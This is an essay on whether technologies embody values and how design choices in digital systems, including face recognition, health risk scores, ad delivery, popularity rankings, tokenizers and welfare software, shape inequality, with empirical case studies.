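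On this account, the camera's inequality is not built in, because nobody designed the camera to produce it. A critic could say at most that, if the engineers meant to serve all customers equally, they failed to make a camera that embodies equality.

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, raises two objections, which Tollon accepts. First, if the designers' intentions fix an object's value, that value can never change, because nobody can change what the designers intended. Yet people do repurpose objects. Second, the intentions are hard to discover. Design documents help, but one engineer may copy another's product exactly and record a different purpose for it. Two physically identical objects would then embody different values, which is odd if the value is supposed to belong to the object.

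Klenk appeals to affordances instead. An affordance is what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular kind of user. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. Klenk argues that affordances are objective even though they depend on who is acting, much as a thing that would look red to normal observers is red even when nobody is looking at it. An object embodies a value if it enables valuable actions. The camera lets a light-skinned person move about and stay in the picture but does not let a dark-skinned person do so. This is true whatever the designers wanted, so an unintended inequality can count as built in.

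Tollon adds that affordances differ in how much they matter to a person and in how strongly they invite an action. The same forest path can be a way out of the trees for one walker and the way home for another. To show how strong an invitation can be, Tollon reports that participation in pensions among eligible private-sector workers in Britain rose by 37 percent when employers began to enrol staff unless they opted out. These distinctions help us judge how bad an inequality is. The camera's fault is a nuisance to someone who sits still, but a serious problem for a teacher who walks around while teaching by video.

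Johnson and Verdicchio object that affordances are not in the artifact. A knife's handle affords gripping only in relation to someone who can grip it. That is true, but an object's design can still change effects that are not located in the object. Whether a key fits also depends on the lock, but a locksmith can change the fit by filing the key.

Miller puts more weight on physical features and how long they last. He proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. This test is so demanding that even armrests on a public bench might fail it, since they help old people stand up as well as stop homeless people from lying down. The camera fits the test badly, because no one needed its trouble with dark skin for a value-laden purpose,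 and the engineers may have chosen their method for an innocent reason, such as speed.

But Miller offers his test only as a sufficient condition, and he has a separate argument for the camera. He thinks that seemingly unintended results can reveal makers' tacit judgements about whose needs count. He compares the camera to early colour film, whose pigments captured light skin tones well but made darker skin look monotonous. Photo developers calibrated their colours with a standard card that showed a white woman. On this reasoning, an unintended inequality counts if it expresses a judgement, even an unspoken one. One faulty camera is weak evidence of such a judgement, but the card is better evidence because somebody chose the photograph and a whole trade kept using it.

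Miller thinks it is worth saying that a value is in the object as well as in its maker because objects last. A company may change its mind while its product goes on working as before. The planners of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people from the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water pipes and cables. Old software can also be hard to replace. Miller cites a 2016 government report that 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled America's nuclear arsenal. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems partly because odd-looking lines of code may be repairs whose purpose nobody remembers. Hewlett-Packard could perhaps have fixed its camera with an update, but Miller asks what might happen if a similar fault occurred in a driverless car that had to recognise pedestrians.

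Heyndels allows most explicitly for unintended inequality, using the concept of functions. Some functions explain why a thing exists. Light switches, for example, exist because people want to turn lights on and off. Other functions are contributions to what a larger system can do, as a battery contributes to a car's capacity to carry people. Both kinds can be unintended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and survive partly for that reason, without any member of the tribe being aware of it. The camera has an unintended function of the second kind. Alongside other products that work less well for the same people, it helps to sustain a wider pattern of inequality, and so it goes against the value of fairness. Researchers can establish this empirically, by gathering data and ruling out other explanations, which also answers Pitt's complaint that nobody can find the values.

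Contribution alone is too broad a standard, because almost everything contributes to almost everything. Heyndels admits that a water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's company and to the global economy. By that standard, the desk under the camera also helps to sustain racial inequality. Comparing designs would narrow the standard, because a different camera might have reduced the gap between users and a different desk would not. With this restriction, Heyndels's harmful unintended functions come very close to design-level properties.

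### The constructivist challenge

Pitt denies that objects contain values. Constructivists in STS go further and doubt that an object has any fixed effects to evaluate, because people decide what it is and what to do with it, an idea known as interpretive flexibility. Tollon describes how companies first aimed the microwave oven at single men, and shops displayed it beside video recorders. When that market ran out, retailers moved it next to the refrigerators and sold a lighter-coloured version to women. The later ovens presumably heated food in much the same way as before.

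Johnson and Verdicchio's harsher example is the Iron Dome, an AI-based system that shoots down missiles. Israelis may see it as a defence of Israeli lives, while other people see it as a tool of hegemony. They also ask what happens to the supposedly embedded value of defence when Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, although nobody has changed the code. Van de Poel and Kroes could answer that the system still embodies the value but no longer realises it. That answer does not help with the disagreement between the groups, which inspecting the code would not resolve.

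Their example of a job advertisement bears more directly on inequality. A social network sells each advertising space by auction, taking into account what advertisers will pay and how likely the user is to click. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, and fewer women than men saw it. Companies with products to sell compete hard for the attention of young women, so it costs more to show them an advertisement. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias arose from the code together with the advertisers' bids, stereotypes about women as consumers, and the meaning people gave to the result, and was not in the code itself. They warn that designers who look only at the code will think better code is the only remedy.

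They are right about the causes, but the rules of the auction are also part of the design. If the network required job advertisements to reach men and women equally often, the gap in who saw them would shrink, even though other advertisers still wanted young women's attention just as much. So the inequality is a design-level property, even if no line of the program mentions gender. It also depends on the context, because the original auction might produce no gap in a market where men's and women's attention cost the same.

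Interpretive flexibility challenges the inherent claim most. Showing that no workable design avoids an inequality requires ruling out every use that people might find for those designs, and people often find uses that nobody expected. The robust claim can still be defended, but only if researchers study groups who understand the product differently, instead of assuming that everyone resembles the makers' typical customer. The contributing claim is unaffected, because it concerns a single setting in which people already have their own meanings and habits.

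One buyer of the camera may regard its face tracking as a toy while another may depend on it for work, so the same failure matters more to the second. A third may get round the problem with a brighter lamp. But nobody can make the software find a face by thinking about it differently. Miller similarly argues that people can interpret Pitt's stadium in many ways, but a dingy set of a dozen bleachers would not support all of those interpretations. A more radical constructivist might say that the camera's error rate is itself an interpretation. That doubt would apply equally to any claim that users or institutions caused the inequality, so it gives no reason to blame the context rather than the design.

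### From "unanticipated" to "unintended"

Outside philosophy, people who want to separate a design from its harms are more likely to call the harms "unintended consequences". Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase to a 1936 article by Merton, which was actually about *unanticipated* consequences. Merton asked what stops people from foreseeing the results of their actions. One obstacle is ignorance, and another is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. A third is what he called "the imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want an immediate result so much that they do not consider any others. The camera's engineers might have met any of these. They might not have known that their method was sensitive to skin colour, or they might have assumed that a method that found their own faces would find everyone's. Or perhaps they were so keen to sell the product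 that nobody asked whether it would work for everyone.

Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended". Frank de Zwart, a policy scholar whose 2015 work Parvin and Pollock summarise, objects that the two words mean different things. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy, but expects it and advises her not to drive. De Zwart thinks the confusion is convenient for academics who study public policy, because if they assume that policymakers did not know about a harm, they only have to reveal it. Explaining why policymakers knowingly went ahead is, in his view, harder and more important.

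Parvin and Pollock argue that the confusion is convenient for designers too, because "unintended" suggests that nobody could have known. In their smart-city conversation, the feminist scholar gives her warnings before the next generation of the technology arrives, so the enthusiast cannot plead ignorance. He leaves the problems to policymakers, and also says that the early phases will gather data on some of them, that the city must not fall behind other cities, and that hospital waits fall under a different budget. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", in which a designer claims authority over a small area and no power outside it. This looks modest but leaves the foreseeable harm to somebody else. They add that designers readily take credit for unplanned consequences that turn out to be good.

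Merton wrote that, strictly speaking, an action's consequences are only the things that would not have happened without it. Patients would have waited at the hospital whether or not the city rebuilt its traffic lights, so the wait in the scholar's objection is not a consequence of the new system, intended or otherwise. The wait is a reason to think that the city could do more good by spending the money elsewhere. The surveillance would be a consequence, because the new system would create it.

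### How far the criticism goes

Parvin and Pollock are convincing about the phrase, but some harms are unforeseeable. Andrews points out that better data cannot remove every uncertainty, since nobody can be sure how other people will respond to a new technology. People may also fail to anticipate harm because of incompetence or bad incentives rather than a moral lapse. Andrews cites a hospital that tried to reduce medical errors by introducing a computer system for doctors' orders. Patient deaths rose significantly because the system did not perform as its planners had expected.

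Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm often depends on how precisely we describe it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Johnson and Verdicchio discuss, learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Trolls coordinated to teach it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Nobody could have predicted the particular tweets, but it was much easier to predict that some strangers would try to make a public chatbot say offensive things, and a company can prepare for that without knowing the exact words.

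Hindsight also makes harms look more obvious than they were. Once the video of the camera had appeared, it was obvious that Hewlett-Packard should have tried it on more Black faces. Before the launch, skin colour might have been one item on a long list of things to test, along with beards, glasses and poor light, and critics afterwards remember only the item that mattered. A fair judgement would depend on what the company knew or could easily have found out. Hewlett-Packard may still deserve strong criticism by that standard, because makers of colour film had run into a similar problem long before. The smart-city conversation avoids the hindsight problem because its warnings come before any harm. But it doesn't show how likely the harms were or whether they happened.

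Even a harm that everyone foresees may be worth accepting. The doctor is right to prescribe the painkiller if the pain is bad enough, and a city might reasonably accept some risk of hacking to save lives. Parvin and Pollock, however, call the choice between mass surveillance and faster ambulances a false trade-off, and suggest that the city consider other ways to reduce congestion, such as better public transport. They are right that planners should compare a foreseen harm with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing. But someone also has to show that better public transport would get ambulances through traffic as quickly, and what it would cost, and Parvin and Pollock do not try to.

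The painkiller also differs from the traffic system in that the patient gets both the relief and the drowsiness, and she can refuse the drug. In the city, the person whose ambulance arrives sooner may not be the person the police track through the new sensors, and neither can easily avoid the streets. Foreseen harms need a stronger justification if they fall on people who gain little and had no say.

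### Blame and effect

Imagine four companies that sell physically identical cameras, all of which fail to detect dark-skinned faces equally often. The first company's managers wanted to discourage Black customers. The second found the fault in testing and sold the camera anyway. The third never tested the camera on anyone with dark skin. The fourth paid a reputable laboratory to test it on a wide range of people, and the laboratory wrongly reported that it worked for all of them.

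Customers of all four companies have the same experience, and a better camera would help them all equally. Yet on van de Poel and Kroes's account, only the first company's camera could embody the inequality. That is a strange result for anyone who wants to know who gains and who loses from a product.

The companies do deserve different amounts of blame, with the first deserving the most and the fourth perhaps none. The third did not know about the fault, but Heyndels argues that ignorance can itself be culpable and that people who create new technologies for many users have a great responsibility to assess the possible harm. How culpable the third company's ignorance is presumably depends on how much the missing test would have cost and whether anyone had warned the company.

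Pitt feared that people would excuse themselves by attributing values to objects. But saying that a camera's design produces an inequality does not excuse anyone, because the people who designed it could have chosen differently. Miller replies that people can also excuse themselves by claiming that technology is neutral, as when arms dealers say that they only supply tools. He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral.

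Intentions can also help predict what a company will do next. The fourth company will probably be glad to correct the fault once it learns of it. The first may release an update when newspapers find out, then bring the fault back in the next model.

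## Which design choices in digital systems change who benefits?

The four imaginary companies sold identical cameras, so comparing their products would not show how design changes who benefits. Researchers would need to compare different designs in the same context. Companies rarely let outsiders arrange such a comparison, and several famous studies of biased software compare groups of users rather than designs. The studies below come closer, though some hold the context fixed much better than others.

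### What the system predicts

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools. They had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured.

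The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of risk scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found little wrong.

But the hospital wanted to find patients in need, and cost is a poor measure of need if some people get less care for the same illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap in cost, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where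 the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers then trained three predictors. All three used the same hospital records and the same method, and none used race. They differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers tested each one on a third of the data, which they had kept out of training.

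| What the software predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk 3 percent | That group's share of all costs | That group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

If the programme has 1,000 places and fills them from the top of the list, Black patients get 141 of them when the software predicts cost and 267 when it predicts illness. The patients, their records and the gap in spending are the same in both cases, so the inequality is a property of the design. However, the patients selected by predicted illness account for less of the hospital's future spending, which matters to a programme that exists partly to save money.

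Black patients made up only 11.9 percent of the whole sample, so they were overrepresented even among the patients the cost predictor selected. An evaluator who compared the selected patients with the population would have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. To see the problem, an evaluator has to compare equally ill patients, using a measure of illness that is not based on their bills.

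The study is better known for a simulation in which the Black share of patients above the commercial software's 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The increase measures how far the software was from treating equal illness equally. A hospital could not select patients this way, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, while the 26.7 percent came from a working predictor.

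Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, so the hospital is also a test of whether human judgement can make up for a poor design. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of risk scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. The doctors corrected very little of the gap, presumably because the score had already shaped whom they considered.

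The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a prediction target that combined cost with health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They were still developing a version for general use when the article appeared.

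The national result extends the finding well beyond one hospital and gives some support to the robust claim, at least for the United States. But the gap still depends on context. In a country where hospitals spent the same on equally ill patients of every race, predicting cost would do much less harm, and changing the target might not change the racial balance.

### What data it learns from

The video of the Hewlett-Packard camera showed only two people, but *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested a related technology on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It measured how often software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misidentified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The highest error rate among the three companies was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned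 women.

Buolamwini and Gebru also found that light-skinned faces made up most of the field's standard photograph collections. This imbalance may have caused the errors, but a difference in error rates between groups cannot establish the cause. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini provided better evidence in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), for which they ran the three companies' new versions on the same test set. For darker-skinned women, the error rate of the Face++ software had fallen from 34.5 to 4.1 percent, Microsoft's from 20.8 to 1.5 percent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

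When the changed software was tested on the same photographs, most of the gap had disappeared in little more than a year, so it could not have been a limit of the technology. It is less certain that new data closed the gap, because Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, and outsiders could not test the two changes separately. The companies also knew what sort of photograph the auditors used, so their software may have improved more on well-lit official portraits than on snapshots taken in a dark room.

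Police use face searches to find out who a person is, which is also a different task from guessing the person's sex. In 2019 the American standards agency, NIST, published a test of 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms produced false matches, mistaking two people for the same person, 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. The rates were generally highest for African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones.

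Several algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low rates of false matches for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter, since developers in China probably had more pictures of East Asian people, but NIST did not see the training data and offered this only as a possible explanation. It also found some search algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between groups, which is strong evidence against the idea that unequal errors are inherent in face recognition. NIST has continued to test new algorithms as developers submit them, and the size of the gaps it measured in 2019 describes that year's products.

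### What it optimises

Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that their advertisement for science and engineering jobs reached fewer women than men because advertising to women cost more. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this explanation on Facebook by showing the same advertisement to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw it with the smallest budgets, but less than 45 percent with the largest. An advertiser with little money can therefore reach mostly men even when trying to reach everyone.

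Facebook's auction also takes into account how likely each user is to respond, so Ali and colleagues then kept the target audience and budget the same and changed the advertisement. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 80 percent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 percent female. The results for job advertisements, which also shared a target audience, were nearly as lopsided. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 percent female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black.

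Users might have caused this if men clicked on the lumber jobs and the software adjusted to their clicks. To rule that out, the researchers made pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. Delivery still differed depending on the hidden picture. Users could not have reacted to an image they couldn't see, so the software must have classified it and predicted who would be interested.

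These findings show where the skew arises, but they do not compare two designs for Facebook. The researchers varied the advertisement and the budget, which advertisers choose, while Facebook's rule for delivering advertisements stayed the same. Measuring how much difference the rule makes required changing it.

Legal pressure eventually led Facebook to change how it delivers some advertisements. It first settled several lawsuits by removing options to target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. This did not fix delivery, since the skewed audiences Ali found had appeared without any such targeting. In 2022 the company, now called Meta, reached a settlement with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements. It introduced a Variance Reduction System for them in 2023 and later extended it to employment and credit, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination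 in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

Meta's system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with the group's share of eligible views, meaning views of any advertisement by people this advertiser was willing to reach. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between these shares. If women account for 50 percent of eligible views but 60 percent of the advertisement's views, and men account for the rest, each group's share differs by 10 percentage points and the variance is 10 points. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the variance. The settlement requires a variance by race of no more than 10 points for 81 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

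Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, switched Meta's mitigation system on and off from outside the company by running each of six advertisements twice and labelling it as housing only once. None was really about housing. They were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and each ran for a day on a budget of $20. Three audiences for each advertisement, with separate tests for race and gender, gave 36 pairs. This is close to a true design comparison, because the same advertisement was delivered under two different rules. The main weakness is that the two copies may have faced different competition, because they were sent to different random samples of people to keep them from bidding against each other.

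Meta's system worked by its own measure. The variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10 in all 18 with it. These figures somewhat overstate its effect, because the researchers could not see Meta's target percentages and estimated them from the average of the advertisements that ran with the system on. But the change for the hair product does not depend on that estimate. Its audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent Black with it.

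The gain came with drawbacks that Meta did not bear. On average, the system reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement than before, which philosophers call levelling down. This hardly matters for a hair product, but if the advertisement were for a flat or a job, the audience would become more balanced without anyone being more likely to hear about it.

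Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the settlement, which counts views instead of people. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman gets a perfect score for gender. The targets also give every advertisement above a minimum size the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all views. A company could therefore meet the 81 percent target by correcting only the smaller advertisements, which would leave most views uncorrected, although there is no evidence that Meta does this.

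The voluntary extension looks weaker than the legally required version. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55 to 60 percent of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with no correction. They also tried an alternative they call budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. Meta's correction did reduce one inequality, but the lost reach was also a result of its design, since a different correction could have reduced the same inequality with less waste.

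### How it ranks

Shops, news sites and music services often show how popular each item already is. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how this affects the items. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to as many songs as they liked and download any for free.

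In each of two experiments, the website assigned visitors to groups at random. About a fifth saw the songs without any information about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for people who saw the counts.

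The researchers measured inequality among the songs with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally apply to incomes. It is based on the difference between every pair of songs in their share of all downloads:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

Here mᵢ is the market share of song i and S is the number of songs. The result is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if a single song out of many gets every download. Since the shares add up to 1, the bottom of the fraction simplifies to 2S.

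If four songs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the downloads, the differences between the six pairs are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 100 points, or 1.0. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 2.0, and dividing by 8 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the shares were 65, 25, 5 and 5 percent, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5.

The original article shows its results in a bar chart, but *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the values.

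| Gini coefficient of downloads | No download counts | Download counts (average of eight worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Experiment 2: most downloaded first, if counts shown | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Showing the counts raised the coefficient by 0.10 in the first experiment, and both showing them and sorting by them raised it by 0.31 in the second. Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, so every sorted world was more unequal than any unsorted one. They compare the difference to that between income inequality in France or Spain, with a coefficient of about 0.34, and in Nigeria or Peru, with about 0.50.

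Popular songs did better because more people tried them. When the songs were in random order, a visitor who saw the counts had about a 20 percent chance of playing the most popular song and a 7 percent chance of playing an average one. When the songs were sorted, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent. Krumme and colleagues found that once people had played a song, the counts had little effect on whether they downloaded it, which seemed to depend on the song itself. The display changed which songs people played but not their taste, and each extra download then attracted more listeners.

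Chance decided who saw the counts, so the comparison between people who saw them and people who did not is unusually strong for social science. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker because the second had a different layout and different participants, 74 percent of them women against 36 percent in the first. The counts and the sorting also changed together within the second experiment, so the rise of 0.31 reflects their combined effect. Salganik and Watts later repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more international and more often male. Inequality in the sorted worlds was about the same, although the new participants had rather different favourites.

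Ranking also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere, succeeding in one world and failing in another with a similar audience.

A 2022 reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that popularity came to match appeal more closely as choices accumulated, which suggests that such luck partly evens out. Popularity could still become more unequal, even if the winning songs deserved to win. When Krumme and colleagues simulated a much longer run of the second experiment, with 100,000 listens, the results became slightly more predictable while the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. In the real data, however, the coefficient had more or less levelled off by the end of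 the experiment.

AI models may show the same effect. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models, most of them now old. They created 168,480 simulated users, who chose among 48 new songs by title and recommended some of them after reading the lyrics. On average, visible counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices about nine times as much as they had shifted people's, and about four times as much when the list was also sorted. GPT-5, however, came close to the human result when the list was sorted. The comparison with people is inexact because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music. Still, if AI agents do more of people's shopping and searching, popularity rankings may concentrate success even more than they do now.

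These experiments measured inequality between songs, and none recorded whether the winning musicians were richer, whiter or better connected than the losers. In the original experiment they probably were not, because each world started from zero and early luck mattered. On a commercial platform, a record company can buy early attention, and the same ranking rule might then turn its wealth into a lasting advantage in sales.

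### How it encodes text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from the sequences that occur most often in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get a token each. Words in a language that is rare in the sample break into many small pieces, and a single letter may need more than one token.

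In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) tested a range of tokenizers, which split text into units called tokens, on translations of the same sentences in about 200 languages. Some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Because companies charge by the token, speakers of languages that need more tokens pay more for the same service. They also wait longer for an answer, and a model can handle less of their text at once.

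Comparing designs also requires holding the language fixed and changing the tokenizer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o with a new tokenizer in May 2024, it published the number of tokens that the old and new tokenizers needed for a short greeting in 20 languages. The count fell from 27 to 24 in English and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers.

Suppose a business sends a model a million messages of this length at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. With the old tokenizer, the English messages contain 27 million tokens and cost $135.

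| Cost of a million messages at $5 per million tokens | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | $135 | $120 |
| Gujarati | $725 | $165 |
| Gujarati as a multiple of English | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The extra charge for writing in Gujarati falls from $590 to $45. Both groups pay less than before, so this is the reverse of levelling down. However, the new vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as the old one, and a larger vocabulary takes more memory and computation. The comparison also relies on a single greeting that the company picked for an announcement, and longer or more technical texts might show a different ratio.

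Removing the vocabulary would not solve the problem. Petrov and colleagues found that even when models read text one byte (the basic unit of computer storage) at a time, the same text took over four times as many bytes in some languages as in others. The usual standard for storing text uses one byte for each English letter and three for each Gujarati character. Engineers chose this standard long before anyone sold access to language models, and it saved space for people who wrote in English.

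The difference in token counts is the same everywhere, because a given sentence breaks into the same pieces in Ahmedabad and in London. The difference in price depends on how the company bills. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays the same in every language, at least until she reaches a usage limit. A company could therefore remove the extra charge by changing either the tokenizer or its billing, and once it had made one change, the other would not affect the price. With a flat fee, Gujarati speakers would still get slower answers and have less room for their documents.

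### Inequality that the design passes on

Most of these inequalities began outside the software. Black patients already got less care for the same illness, photo collections showed mostly light-skinned people, advertisers competed harder for women's attention, and English dominated the text on the internet. The exception is the music experiment, where the songs differed in appeal but all began with no downloads, and the display produced much of the later gap in downloads.

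The designs in the other cases may also have contributed to unequal results. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, blamed data in 2020 after a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned Barack Obama into a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote on Twitter. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, objects that such statements can place the source of the trouble outside AI, so that developers no longer regard it as their job. The hospital study supports this objection, because its three predictors learned from the same patients' records and still selected very different numbers of Black patients. The developers could not change the unequal spending recorded in the data, but they decided whether patients' past lack of care would count against them.

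The same study shows how little fixing an algorithm may change. A better target gets more Black patients a nurse, but it does not bring a clinic closer to their homes or give them a reason to trust their doctors. Zajko would call this a conservative reform, because it leaves the social order unchanged, and would like developers to build systems that work against inequality at its source. That is a fair criticism of anyone who offers new software as a cure for racial inequality in health, but it does not justify keeping the old target, which gave patients less help one year because they had received less care the year before.

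All five choices made a difference in at least one setting, but the evidence about training data is weaker than the rest because the companies changed other things at the same time. These results are good evidence for the contributing claim. The successful repairs count against the inherent claim, but they do not prove that the gaps can be eliminated, since IBM's software still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women and Gujarati still cost more than English.

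As with surveillance, whether an inequality is inherent also depends on how broadly one defines the kind of technology. A music website can easily avoid concentrating success in a few songs by listing them at random, but if it sorts songs by popularity, concentration may be nearly unavoidable because people look at the top of the list. A critic who thinks an inequality is inherent should therefore say what kind of system she means before anyone tests the claim. Otherwise, each time a redesign removes the inequality, she can narrow her definition until it covers only the faulty design.

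Selection also skews the evidence. Researchers can compare designs only where an alternative exists, and a study is more likely to become famous if the alternative works. It would be just as informative to know when developers tried several designs and the gap stayed the same, but companies have little reason to publish such cases. These five choices show that repair is often possible, but not how often it fails.

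## When welfare software harms the poor, what is at fault?

When welfare software goes wrong, judges, parliamentary inquiries and journalists can obtain the documents, so governments often cannot keep quiet about a failed design as companies can. The documents show what ministers, lawyers and managers did as well as what the software calculated, so researchers can test whether the software's design explains the harm better than bad law or bad administration does.

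The best-known critic of welfare software is the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), she argues that the United States has always used its newest tools against the poor. In the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, digital tracking and automated decisions continue the work of the county poorhouse and of "scientific charity", a movement whose caseworkers investigated which poor people deserved help.

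One of Eubanks's cases is Indiana, where Governor Mitch Daniels handed decisions about welfare eligibility to a private computing company. Call centres and online forms replaced the caseworkers who knew each family, and a missed appointment could count as a "failure to cooperate" and end a claim. Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because she was in hospital with cancer. The state cut her off. She died on 1 March 2009. Eubanks told NPR that Young won her appeal the day after she died and that all her benefits were restored.

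Young might have kept her cover if the system had sent a reminder and waited, if the law had automatically continued it until someone heard her appeal, or if a caseworker had known she was in hospital. Her case alone cannot show which of these was at fault. Eubanks also reports one million denials of benefits, a figure Russell-Prywata highlights in a review. By Eubanks's count this was 54 percent more than in the three years before automation, but a recession had since begun and more people were applying.

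The politics had changed too. *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, a review in Pacific Standard, suggests that Eubanks is sometimes too quick to put technology at the centre of the story, and notes that Daniels had opposed public assistance for decades before he hired the company. On this view, the software only carried out a harsh policy, and a governor with only paper forms would have found another way to refuse people.

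### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a more exact test, because anyone can check its central calculation by hand. The Department of Human Services used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints the official description of the procedure. A computer compared the income a person had reported to the department with the income her employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department told her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or accepted the employers' figure, the program averaged her income by dividing that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. The department then billed her for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received.

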